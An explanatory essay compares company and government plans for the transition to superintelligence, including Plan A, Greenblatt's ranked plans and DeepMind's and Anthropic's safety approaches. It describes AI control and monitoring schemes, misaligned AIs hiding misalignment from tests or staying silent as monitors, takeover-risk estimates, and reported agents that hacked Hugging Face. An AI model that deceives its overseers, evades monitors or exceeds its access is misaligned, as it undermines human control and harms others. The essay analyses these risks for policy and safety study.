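# Government and Company Plans for the Transition to Superintelligence: What They Should Contain and Whether They Can Work

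## What a transition plan is and who has written one

A transition plan is a document that sets out what a company or government will do, and under what conditions, in the period leading up to superintelligence. Superintelligence means AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task. No developer has demonstrated such a system, but several companies say they are working towards one. Few written plans exist, and several of them are proposals by outsiders that no company or government is obliged to adopt.

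Transition plans go back at least to May 2023, when Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever signed OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*. They thought AI could conceivably exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years. They called for safety research, an international inspection agency and coordination between developers, but set no deadlines.

### The basic terms

Definitions of superintelligence differ. OpenAI's 2023 post places it well above artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill for the US Congress, counts any system that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and also any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Matching people across a broad range of tasks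 is a much lower bar than beating the best experts at nearly everything, so a company could keep a promise never to build superintelligence in OpenAI's sense and still break the proposed law.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend, including in situations that nobody tested. This is difficult partly because of how developers make these systems. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, explains that developers train a very large program to predict text rather than writing in its abilities one by one. This produces a broad and poorly understood intelligence, and developers then use further training to draw out the behaviour they want. Nobody wrote down the resulting aims, so people have to infer them from tests. Control is the fallback, a set of arrangements that keep a system from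 doing serious harm even if its aims turn out to be wrong.

Recursive self-improvement is AI development that AI speeds up, so that each generation of systems helps to build the next. In this broad sense it has begun. Anthropic stated in its stock market filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. Many writers keep the phrase for a stronger case, in which models create their successors on their own. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he does not expect that to be safe for successive frontier models (the most capable at any given time). The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to how near this stronger case is. OpenAI's progress in pretraining, the text-prediction stage, sped up steeply in 2026, but the company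 credits mainly long-term research and spending on computing power, and automation only in part, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

A safety framework is a company's published set of rules for which safeguards must be in place once a model has a given dangerous capability. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is safe enough for a given use. Plan A, a proposal for a verified US–China slowdown, includes a sketch of a safety case. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, published the plan as *AI 2040* in July 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a sympathetic account by a blogger who contributed some of the plan's text, explains the argument that AIs as able as the top human geniuses can work safely in guarded data centres even if they are misaligned. The connections out would be so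 slow that copying a model would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries would watch every action and pass anything suspicious to human monitors, and red teams (people and AIs who attack the defences on purpose) would keep looking for gaps. The same defences would not hold a superintelligence, and the plan does not claim that they would.

### "Super Intelligence" in American federal usage

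On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump signed an executive order that gave the term "Super Intelligence" a second meaning in the United States. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), reprinted in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The order uses the definition that US law already gives for artificial intelligence. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* summarises that definition as machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set, which would include a service that recommends films.

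The order does not change statutes or older documents, so both the old and new terms are now in use. It also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition reflecting what the order calls the capabilities of today's frontier systems. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, notes that the rebranding reuses an existing technical term.

Readers can therefore no longer tell from the title of an American document whether it concerns superintelligence. The Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force, for example, coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI, including ordinary fraud, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Companies may also have to use the term. In late November Trump said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies, would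 make it mandatory, although The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) points out that a binding rule would probably need a formal rulemaking and could face a free-speech challenge.

### Plans, forecasts, principles and frameworks

A full plan covers actions, the conditions that trigger them, the people responsible, the resources and the dates. By that standard, Plan A is incomplete. It has actions (locate the world's AI chips and move them into data centres that both countries can inspect), conditions (a ceiling on capabilities that the two governments raise together) and dates (an agreement in 2029, superintelligence in 2040). It is weakest on who would carry it out. Astral Codex Ten concedes that the story simply assumes American leaders are wise and far-sighted, while every other country has to behave believably.

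The same group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, was a forecast that a race between AI companies would end in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Events can prove a forecast wrong, but nobody can carry it out or breach it. In *AI 2040*, their post launching Plan A, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) insist that the new scenario shows what should happen, not what will. Yet only the agreement itself is purely a recommendation, which they make without expecting it to be adopted. They offer the events that follow it as predictions. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, records the complaint that this conflates prediction with aspiration. The complaint is fair as a warning about how to read the document. Evidence that Washington and Beijing will never sign such a deal would lower the plan's chances without weakening the case for it, but evidence that the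 deal would collapse within two years would damage the plan itself.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* is a statement of principles. Altman and Brockman published it on 30 November 2026, as Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports. They propose evolving limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and ask developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive capability threshold. The statement contains no figure for any threshold, no deadline and no named person who would decide, so an outsider could hardly show that OpenAI had broken it. Pachocki's essay, published eight days earlier, is closer to a plan because it suggests a quantity to measure and a kind of milestone to reach before going further. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded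 for Anthropic on 4 December with the company's own figures and a list of the measure's drawbacks, and the two companies are still discussing how to measure capabilities.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, now in its third version, is the standard example of a safety framework. It covers what the company must do about the risks of its own models. Such a framework can work without any view on where development should end, what governments should prepare or what happens if a rival has no framework. Version 3 comes with a roadmap of intended safety work, which brings it closer to being a transition plan.

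### Why people are asking for plans now

The companies have begun to set dates for their goals. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI set a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher and said that, by its own measurements, it already had an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction. In November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that superintelligence "is arriving", in a statement carried in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He said that models still need know-how, plumbing and experimentation, rather than more intelligence, to greatly surpass people in every field. Both companies have a stake in these claims, and Wang's diagnosis is an opinion.

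The record of capabilities gives them some support. Pachocki tracks it with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it has not seen. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, and lower is better. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 scored 0.91 and could reason usefully in steps. Pachocki writes that transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics came below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, going from 0.99 to 0.8 is like narrowing the choice from 2.7 equally likely tokens to 2.2. Nobody could have predicted the new abilities from those numbers. Pachocki expects more of them between 0.70 and 0.68 and says OpenAI does not know what they will be, which is a decent argument for planning. In *AI #196*, his newsletter of 26 November, Mowshowitz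 reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. A newsletter is weak evidence for this, though the proof is reportedly in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differ by decades. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports a median forecast for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters (forecasters with outstanding records), assuming it arrives before 2100. The forecasting site Metaculus, in its July 2026 list of questions on AGI, gave October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The AI Futures Project expects companies to build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years. Definitions explain some of the spread, but not all of it. The institute's definition,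 for example, requires a system better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Governments risk running out of time to write a plan if they wait for the experts to agree, and risk spending heavily on a problem that is twenty years away if they assume 2028.

In an accident in the summer of 2026, autonomous agents built by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to do safety and security work. It now says it keeps making such decisions without knowing whether other developers work to comparable standards.

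Astral Codex Ten complains that "nobody has a plan" beyond regulating a little more, a little less, or reacting as things come up, and argues that regulating or reacting requires knowing what one is aiming for. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, similarly accuses AI company leaders of rejecting the idea of letting AIs take charge while having no better solution to offer. By contrast, *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long critique by the pseudonymous CA23 (2026), credits Anthropic with one of the very few fully laid-out plans. Yet CA23 has to infer that plan from Anthropic's conduct, and nobody can hold a company to a plan that outsiders must reconstruct in this way.

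### The documents

The 2023 post, the Anthropic policy and Plan A are among several such documents. Google DeepMind set out its approach to technical safety in April 2025. That year, Joshua Clymer, a safety researcher, wrote a plan for an AI developer, and Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote a report on the strategies open to governments. OpenAI issued policy papers in April and June 2026.

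So far, the American government has set up a task force to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role. Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to report. Eastern Eye notes that the White House is not presenting it as a conventional regulator. Clayton has since said that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat". MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reports that the Force is considering mandatory incident reports.

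| Document | Author | Date | Addressee | Scope | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Governance of superintelligence* | OpenAI | May 2023 | Developers and governments | Coordination, inspection, safety research | No |
| Approach to technical safety | Google DeepMind | April 2025 | Researchers and developers | Technical safeguards | No |
| Plan for a developer | Clymer | 2025 | An AI company | One developer's conduct | No |
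| Report on government strategies | Barnett and Scher | 2025 | Governments and researchers | National and international strategy | No |
| Responsible Scaling Policy v3, with roadmap | Anthropic | February 2026 | Anthropic itself | Risks of its own models | Own commitment, which it can revise |
| Two policy papers | OpenAI | April and June 2026 | Policymakers | Public policy on advanced AI | No |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | AI Futures Project | July 2026 | Governments, above all the US | Verified slowdown, superintelligence in 2040 | No |
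| Super Intelligence Force report | US federal task force | Due by 1 February 2027 | The president | Federal role in AI | No, recommendations only |

### Questions for comparing them

A transition plan starts with its end point, because the rest of the plan depends on it. Plan A delays superintelligence until 2040, the Sanders–Casar bill would ban it, and OpenAI wants a limit that moves as safeguards improve and human capabilities grow. Each choice implies a pace and a technical approach. A developer that plans to stop near human level can rely on control, while one that plans to go far beyond it needs alignment that works.

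A plan that includes pausing needs triggers, meaning measurable conditions that oblige someone to act, and it needs to say who has the authority to declare that a trigger has been met. Two related issues are government capacity, meaning whether the state has the staff, information and legal powers to do what the plan assigns it, and distribution, meaning who gets the income and power that advanced AI creates. On income, Plan A proposes a dividend for every citizen, a large promise that depends on its own forecast of extraordinary growth.

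International terms matter to any plan that asks one country to slow down, because its rivals have to slow down too and the country needs some way to check that they have. Every plan also rests on assumptions about timing, rivals or whether the safety methods work. These assumptions may be wrong, and the better plans explain what happens if they are. The plans differ most in enforcement. The Sanders–Casar bill threatens offenders with up to 20 years in prison and companies with dissolution. The accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September, which Trump called "morally binding", is voluntary.

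## Choosing how fast to go and where to stop

Every transition plan has to settle how fast AI development should go and at what level of capability, if any, it should stop. Lead time, the period a developer or country can spend on safety before a rival catches up, limits both choices. A company three months ahead cannot hold its systems at human level for three years and still be in front.

### How much time each plan buys

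In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, ranked five plans by the political will they need and the lead time they provide. Plan A needs strong international cooperation and yields about ten years for safety work. In Plan B the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C the leading AI company is two to nine months ahead, uses that time for safety work, and then hands work over to its AIs quickly and perhaps clumsily. Plan D has almost no institutional support. A small team inside the company uses a limited share of the company's computing power to do what safety research it can and prepare a plausibly safe handover. In Plan E hardly anyone is trying to reduce the risk, and the useful work is to build political will.

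Greenblatt put the risk of AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. He still concluded that people who want to lower the risk should work mainly on Plans C and D, which puts much of the burden on the staff and leaders of AI companies.

Nine months later he co-wrote *AI 2040* with five others. It reuses the letters for what the United States does in 2029, when the scenario branches. Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), a business writer's guide to the document and its supplements, collects the authors' estimates for each option.

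| Letter | 2025 ranking | *AI 2040* | Chance of avoiding takeover | Odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | International cooperation, about 10 years | Verified US–China slowdown | 72% | 3–15% |
| B | US government secures 1–3 years | Sabotage of China's programme | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | (no equivalent) | US regulation, no sabotage | 45% | 8–25% |
| C | Leading company uses a 2–9 month lead | Leading company spends part of its lead | 40% | 10–20% |
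| D | Small team in an unwilling company | Race, with at least 1% of resources on safety | 25% | 25–50% |
| E | Almost no effort | Race, with less than 1% on safety | No estimate | No estimate |
| S | (no equivalent) | Indefinite shutdown | No estimate | No separate estimate |

The chances of avoiding takeover are median guesses by Eli Lifland, one of the authors, for attempts that begin in early 2029. He says he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers. The last column shows the range of five authors' odds. A July podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, puts the odds of Plan A or something like it slightly higher, at 5–20%.

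"Plan B" is the most confusing label because it means different things in the 2025 ranking and in *AI 2040*. A US government that secured a two-year lead through export controls and better security would fit Plan B in the 2025 ranking, but would be closer to C+ in *AI 2040*. In the much more violent Plan B of *AI 2040*, the president merges the big American laboratories into one project, other countries cannot check what it is doing, and cyberattacks on China's programme turn into physical sabotage. By 2031 the president is under pressure to choose between handing control to the AIs and escalating towards war. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement complained that the scenario leaves out a government takeover of the AI companies, although this Plan B comes close to one.

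In Plan C, the leading company reluctantly pauses, its competitors catch up, and the companies persuade the president that they can spend 20% of their computing power on safety and still stay ahead of China. In Plan D, the default, AI automates coding in early 2030 and reaches superintelligence about a year later. By then, 200 researcher-years of safety work have been done, compared with the million that Plan A allows for.

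The authors disagree about how much this extra time is worth. Hamamoto reports that Thomas Larsen, who led the project, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the organisation, put the risk of takeover under Plan C at about 70%, while Greenblatt puts it at about 20%. The individual authors' figures for Plan A imply a risk of 19–30%. If Greenblatt is right about Plan C, a few months of one company's lead provide much of the protection that a long treaty would, and the argument for the treaty depends more on preventing war and the concentration of power.

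### Plan A from 2029 to 2040

Plan A would slow research on more capable AI systems, but the use of AI would grow quickly throughout. Axios' *First look* (2026) summed up the plan as a call to "slow everything down", which is accurate only for the research.

In 2029 the United States proposes a deal and China accepts. Both stop all new training runs while inspectors establish where the world's AI chips are, but existing models go on serving customers. Research resumes in 2030 under four principles. Governments prohibit runaway acceleration in which AI automates AI research. Companies publish almost everything about how they train their models. Firms in many countries can then catch up with the frontier, so no single project gets far ahead. Progress must also be reversible, so the two governments favour larger training runs over better algorithms, because they can switch off a data centre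 but can't recall a leaked algorithm. If the deal breaks down, the data centres built under it are to be destroyed. Otherwise, Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours, the race would restart with ten or a hundred times as much computing power.

The two countries raise the ceiling on AI capabilities between 2030 and 2035, then stop once AI equals or surpasses top human experts in every field. The plan relies on its guarded data centres to contain such systems. Another reason to stop there, according to Astral Codex Ten, is that the systems would be similar enough to current ones that current alignment techniques might mostly work on them.

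Containment is weaker than it looks because AI abilities are uneven. A system that only just matches the best experts in its weakest field will be far better than them in its strongest. If that field is hacking or persuasion, the defences have to withstand a system more capable than a human genius. The plan's remedy is to deliberately train some misaligned models under extreme precautions, measure how well they can hack and manipulate people, and check that the defences would withstand those abilities. This works only if the ceiling on capability is based on a system's most dangerous abilities rather than its average.

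In the scenario, the stop lasts about five years, and AIs do most of the alignment research during it. Kokotajlo gives several reasons why a few months would not be enough. A misaligned AI that understands its situation may hide its misalignment until it no longer needs to, so developers cannot simply test, fix and repeat. They will probably have to halt and redo training several times on the way to superintelligence, and those delays add up. Safe methods may also be slower. He doubts that a decade would be enough for human researchers alone, but thinks a few years could be enough for a billion AIs of human-level ability thinking a hundred times faster, though that estimate depends on the AIs being honest.

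The handover comes in 2040. Astral Codex Ten describes AIs taking over a "sovereignty layer", which includes the power to refuse a nuclear launch ordered during a coup, while elected and party leaders keep making policy. After that, people could no longer shut the AIs down. In the story, the move to superintelligence follows soon afterwards, but it could wait. If the trusted AIs reported that they needed until 2100 to be sure, people should give them that time. Several sympathetic readers think even this handover is too hasty. Mowshowitz reports that he, the authors and Richard Ngo, who helped critique the drafts, would all prefer a slower one.

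The authors have since changed their minds about the first step. In August they suggested that the United States might begin by slowing its own companies and invite China to join later. Under one of their options, companies could automate AI research only with models at least nine months old. Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee in September that the leading laboratories spend about half their computing power on AI research and development, and that cutting this to around 10% would slow the race significantly. He also argues that slowing American laboratories slows Chinese ones, because they build on American progress.

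### Why not go slower?

If a decade of caution is good, three decades might be better. Astral Codex Ten sets out four reasons for thinking otherwise.

The first is that the deal will break down over time. START and New START, the treaties that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, held for decades but ended in 2026, while the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. These lifespans differ too much to predict when a new deal would end. A deal as fragile as the Iranian one would collapse around 2031, long before Plan A reaches its stopping point, while one as durable as START would leave room for a pause into the 2050s. Plan A expects a shutdown agreement to collapse "within a decade or so", yet its own agreement has to last eleven years. It argues that countries will stay in a deal that keeps benefiting them. This has some merit, but growth also gives them new reasons to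 quarrel. By Astral Codex Ten's arithmetic, if the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the United States would pull nine times ahead within ten years.

The second reason is hidden chips. Astral Codex Ten assumes that China could conceal about 1.5% of its computing power (the scenario's main text says no more than about 1%). It reports a calculation from the scenario's own model that a covert project would need more than a decade to turn this into a decisive advantage. The estimate depends on that model, but a hidden project does matter more the longer the open projects stand still. This is also a problem for Plan A, which, 80,000 Hours notes, lets the 2035 pause continue indefinitely if nobody has solved alignment. A decade from the 2029 deal ends in 2039, so a long extension would create the same danger that was supposed to rule out a slower plan.

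Third, training a dangerous system takes a data centre the size of a small city today, but as technology improves it may one day take only a university's hardware. No inspector could then find every project. This is the best of the four arguments, because it holds even if every government keeps its word. How soon that day comes depends partly on policy. Plan A's regulators delay it by holding back algorithmic progress, but its transparency rule hastens it by making any efficient algorithm available to everybody once someone discovers it.

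The last reason, which the main text of *AI 2040* omits, is that nuclear war, engineered pandemics and political decay remain possible while the world waits, and aligned AI could reduce all of these risks. Astral Codex Ten suggests that this reason alone would allow a somewhat longer delay than the others, of decades rather than centuries, but gives no figures. It is hard to see how anyone could estimate when these risks would exceed the risk from AI. One critic of Plan A expects conditions to improve over time instead, noting that Europe has become much more peaceful and democratic since 1926.

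### The off switch and the halt

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) starts from similar fears but reaches a different conclusion. It describes four ways the world might respond to advanced AI.

In the "Light-Touch" scenario, governments mostly leave private companies alone. This is close to the present situation and to Plan D. It brings economic benefits quickly and needs no new institutions, but Barnett and Scher doubt it can last, since governments will want more control as AI becomes militarily important. They also expect open releases to give many people access to dangerous models, and think some weapons, especially biological ones, are much easier to build than to defend against.

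A "US National Project" would have the American government race for a lead in AI and use it to control development worldwide. Central control would make safeguards easier to impose and keep dangerous models from spreading. But the project would have to stay ahead, avoid a war, align its systems and avoid being used to seize power at home. Barnett and Scher rate it high on three of their four risks: loss of control, war and "bad lock-in" (a lasting harmful order, such as a global dictatorship).

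Under a "Threat of Sabotage", countries go slowly because each expects the others to attack any project that gets too far ahead. This needs little cooperation, but security must be strong enough to keep out terrorists and weak enough for rival states to observe and sabotage projects. That balance could disappear if training no longer required many thousands of advanced chips.

The scenario they favour has two parts. The "Off Switch" is the legal, technical and institutional machinery for stopping dangerous AI development on demand. The "Halt" is the decision to use that machinery to impose a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI until the field has justified confidence that it can resume without catastrophe, which might take decades. They rate the risk of loss of control, misuse and war on this path as low, and the risk of lock-in as medium.

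The ratings are the two researchers' own judgements, and the institute they work for has long warned of extinction. Their case for building the switch is easier to accept than their case for using it, because someone who thinks alignment will probably turn out fine can still want a way to stop if it does not. Plan A also needs much of the same machinery, including chip tracking, inspections and agreed limits. The halt leaves open how it would end, since somebody must decide when confidence is justified. Barnett and Scher concede that it is "not a complete strategy".

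### Slowdown or shutdown

*AI 2040* takes a halt more seriously than the table suggests. In its Plan S, governments track most chips, ban research into better algorithms and let existing models keep running, so the public gets about twice as much use of AI as before. Hamamoto quotes *AI 2040* as "sympathetic" to Plan S and open to the possibility that it is better than Plan A. Plan S is simple, which makes it harder for inexpert regulators to botch. *AI 2040* prefers Plan A because it expects any deal to end eventually, and a world that had frozen AI would then resume the race with less alignment research done.

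Nate Soares, who works at the same institute as Barnett and Scher, does not trust the research that Plan A would produce. "Humans working with AIs on alignment are likely to converge on wrong answers," he writes in a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces. He thinks the right answer is probably that nobody can reach superintelligence safely with anything like present methods, and that people who have spent years preparing to go ahead are unlikely to accept it.

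Plan A addresses part of this worry. It begins by trying to make the AIs honest enough not to fake their results, and it allows the pause to continue if the work fails. Together with the monitoring by rival AIs, this would help against an AI that lies. It would do much less about an honest AI that is mistaken, or about officials who, given two safety cases, prefer the one that lets them proceed. Soares accepts that a competent and lucky attempt at Plan A could produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to a shutdown, so he does not regard trying it as "completely fatal".

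Other critics accept the need for a deal but think it should restrict computing power instead of algorithms. Plan A slows algorithms while letting computing power grow to the equivalent of 60 billion Nvidia H100 chips by 2034. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter asked why two governments with the political will for such a deal would not dismantle the chip supply chain instead. They could destroy many of the existing chips, the factories, and the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. The commenter argued that even if the deal then failed, rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years, leaving time to negotiate another.

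The same commenter argues that rules on algorithms would be hard to enforce. If an Indian company published a vague paper on a training technique and its model got subtly better, rivals could copy the technique before an understaffed American agency had worked out whether anyone had broken a rule. He expects such regulation to slow algorithmic progress by a factor of two at most. Chips and factories, by contrast, are physical, and governments already know how to count them and shut them down. The supporter of a milder proposal, "Plan A*", would leave algorithms alone and tightly restrict the supply of chips, and thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios.

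One author replied that dismantling the industry might well be as good as Plan A or better. His doubt was that a covert project with 100,000 hidden chips would have little advantage in a world full of computing power, but might have a large one in a world that had destroyed most of it. The critic answered that chips mostly wear out after about five years, that spies would probably find the project, and that a secret AI in Plan A's world would have huge data centres and a robot workforce to seize. The author concluded that neither option is obviously better. The critics have the stronger case on enforcement but not on what the world would give up, since destroying the industry would postpone most of AI's benefits for decades, whereas Plan A is meant to deliver many of them in the 2030s.

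A third group wants to restrict what researchers may publish, on the grounds that an efficient enough algorithm would make limits on data centres useless. Critics replied that secrecy would leave the public less able to judge whether a system is safe. They added that, under secrecy, the Chinese and American governments would both have the algorithm and could each run it in secret.

### The case for moving fast

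People who favour speed often reject the premise. Semafor reports that accelerationists dismissed Plan A as the work of "doomers" who think superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. That misstates the view behind Plan A, since even Lifland gives an outright race a one-in-four chance of avoiding takeover. Others hold that alignment is an engineering problem which companies will solve because customers want products that behave well, and point out that earlier warnings have not come true so far. Kokotajlo answers that the failures he fears would stay hidden until it was too late. His worry is coherent, but a good safety record could never dispel it.

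Rivalry with China gives even people who take the risk seriously a reason to oppose the deal. One reader of the AI Futures Project's post argued that China would win whatever happened, because it could sign the deal, keep a covert project going and benefit from slower American progress. The plan's supporters partly concede this. One reason Astral Codex Ten gives for expecting China to sign is that it is losing and would want an enforced tie. The United States would therefore be giving up its lead. How much that matters depends on whether the country that reaches superintelligence first would control it.

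According to Barnett and Scher, the national-project version of this argument draws on earlier writing by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Amodei has since published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

Another objection is that Plan A threatens liberty. A commenter on the same post wrote that it would replace the risk of superintelligence with real-time monitoring of all computing by the American and Chinese governments, an "unprecedented intrusion" into the economy and research. Plan A's promise to keep customers' use of AI private and inspect only research partly addresses this concern. But a state that could locate nearly every advanced chip would still have a new kind of power, and it would keep that power even if the danger turned out to be exaggerated.

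Delay also postpones the benefits of superintelligence. Astral Codex Ten supports the plan but acknowledges that holding back technology has historically been one of the worst bets a society can make and has led to preventable poverty and mass death. As a rough calculation, about 60 million people die each year, so if superintelligence could prevent nearly all of those deaths, a ten-year delay would lead to about 600 million preventable deaths, equal to about 7% of the people now alive. Counting only people now alive, and assuming a takeover would kill everyone, the delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of takeover by more than seven percentage points. Lifland's figures imply a reduction of 47 points. Someone who thinks companies will solve alignment in the ordinary course of business would put the reduction close to zero and, on these assumptions, would be right to want to go faster.

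## What companies propose for making superhuman systems safe

Whether a fast plan is reckless depends largely on how good the technical safety methods are. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI have each published some of their methods. All three combine alignment training with control measures, and use AI to check work that people can no longer check alone. Most of these methods are for systems about as capable as top human experts. For far more capable systems, the companies are counting on safety research that AI has yet to do.

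### Google DeepMind: supervision, then containment

The fullest technical account is *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). It covers systems that match or beat the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, a level below superintelligence, and leaves the novel risks of superintelligence to future work. The paper describes its approach as a research agenda with many open problems.

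Four assumptions shape the approach that Shah and colleagues propose. They see nothing in current methods that would stop AI at human level, so they do not rely on human supervisors alone. They think powerful systems could plausibly arrive by 2030, so they favour safeguards that developers can quickly add to their existing training methods. They also think automated research could plausibly speed itself up and leave people little time to react, in which case AI may have to do more of the safety work. Finally, they assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities will not jump far unless inputs such as computing power and research effort jump too.

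The most important assumption is continuity, meaning that general capability improves smoothly as the inputs to AI development increase. If it holds, developers can test their methods on each generation of models and fix them before the next. It could hold even if a decade of progress took a single year, because it relates capability to inputs, not to time. But a model whose general capability improves smoothly can still gain a particular ability that nobody foresaw, and OpenAI expects this of its next models.

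Shah and colleagues focus on misuse, where a person uses AI to do harm, and misalignment, where the AI knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. To prevent misuse, they test whether a model has a dangerous capability. If it does, they train it to refuse harmful requests, limit who can use it, monitor what users do and protect the model from theft. Red teams then try to get past these defences, with extra advantages because real attackers might put in more effort.

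Misalignment is harder to address because the adversary may be the model. To train a model well, someone has to tell its good outputs from its bad ones, which Shah and colleagues compare to a person trying to judge a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. They propose "amplified oversight", which uses AI to help people see why a model produced an output and what is wrong with it. In one version, two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge, so if one copy includes a subtle error, the other has an incentive to expose it. Developers also look for situations in which the model behaves badly and add them to its training, since good behaviour on familiar examples may not carry over to new ones.

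A developer that relied on such debates would have a lot to prove. According to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), it would have to defend four claims:

- Training has come close to an equilibrium, a state in which neither copy could do much better by changing its strategy.
- A system in that state makes mistakes in no more than a small fraction of cases.
- That fraction stays below a set limit while the system keeps learning in use.
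- A system with that error rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The argument also assumes that human judges reward correct answers reliably enough. The claim about outcomes is the hardest to extend to powerful agents. Researchers can probably cope if a model gets a hundred out of a million research questions wrong, but if it takes a million actions inside a company's network, a single bad one may do lasting damage.

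Shah and colleagues expect training to leave some flaws, so they would also treat the model as an untrusted insider. The developer gives it only the access its task requires, logs what it does and watches for anything unusual. A monitor that uses little compute checks everything and sends the most suspicious cases to a more capable monitor that uses more. To test these safeguards, a red team has the model try to defeat them. Shah and colleagues add that developers may want to avoid training a model on its monitor's judgements, because the model could learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it.

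They describe four kinds of argument that a safety case against misalignment could use.

| Argument | What the developer tries to show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The system could not cause severe harm even if it tried | Stops working as capabilities grow |
| Supervision | People or AI monitors would notice harmful behaviour and stop it in time | The AI monitors may be misaligned too, and stay silent |
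| Incentives | Training rewarded the intended goal, so the system pursues it | Real use may present situations that training did not cover |
| Understanding | Analysis of the finished model shows that it produces only safe outputs | Researchers do not understand models well enough |

In April 2025, Shah and colleagues thought the argument from inability was right for existing models but might soon stop applying. By August 2026, OpenAI had determined that its Astra models might have a "critical" level of cyber capability, so developers can no longer take inability for granted. The argument from understanding depends on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, and Shah and colleagues judged that the field was far from being able to support such an argument. Anthropic now includes interpretability as one of several kinds of evidence in its published model assessments.

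Safety cases come from older safety-critical industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises how AI researchers have adapted them. Each case covers only a particular use, so evidence that a model is safe when it answers customers' questions does little to show that the same model is safe when it runs a company's training experiments.

### Anthropic: from a checklist to dated goals

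Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, described some of the company's early thinking in *The Checklist* (Bowman, 2024), though he stressed that the views were his own and that most of his colleagues would disagree with parts of the essay. *The Checklist* divides the work into three stages. The first lasts until AI can replace people in any job they can do remotely, including AI research. In this stage, developers must align such systems well enough to get useful work from them, and build outside safeguards that would hold even if the systems were trying to cause serious harm.

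In the second stage, "Making the AI Systems Do Our Homework", AI of roughly human ability does much of the remaining safety research. By the third, AI is broadly superhuman and developers must already have solved the main problems, because they are unlikely to recover from a major error. Bowman lists no tasks for this stage and hopes that none will be left. The plan's weak point is that the hardest research would have to be done between human-level and superhuman AI, a period he thought might last only a few months.

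Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay from 2025, proposes a procedure for aligning the systems that would do this work. The name comes from the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. Developers train a model and audit it in several ways, such as examining its internal workings and tempting it to misbehave. If they find a warning sign, they look for the cause, go back to an earlier version of the model, change the training and try again. Once the audits find no warning signs, they release the model gradually and keep monitoring it. If they fail repeatedly in the same way, they change plans and explain as well as they can why alignment looks intractable.

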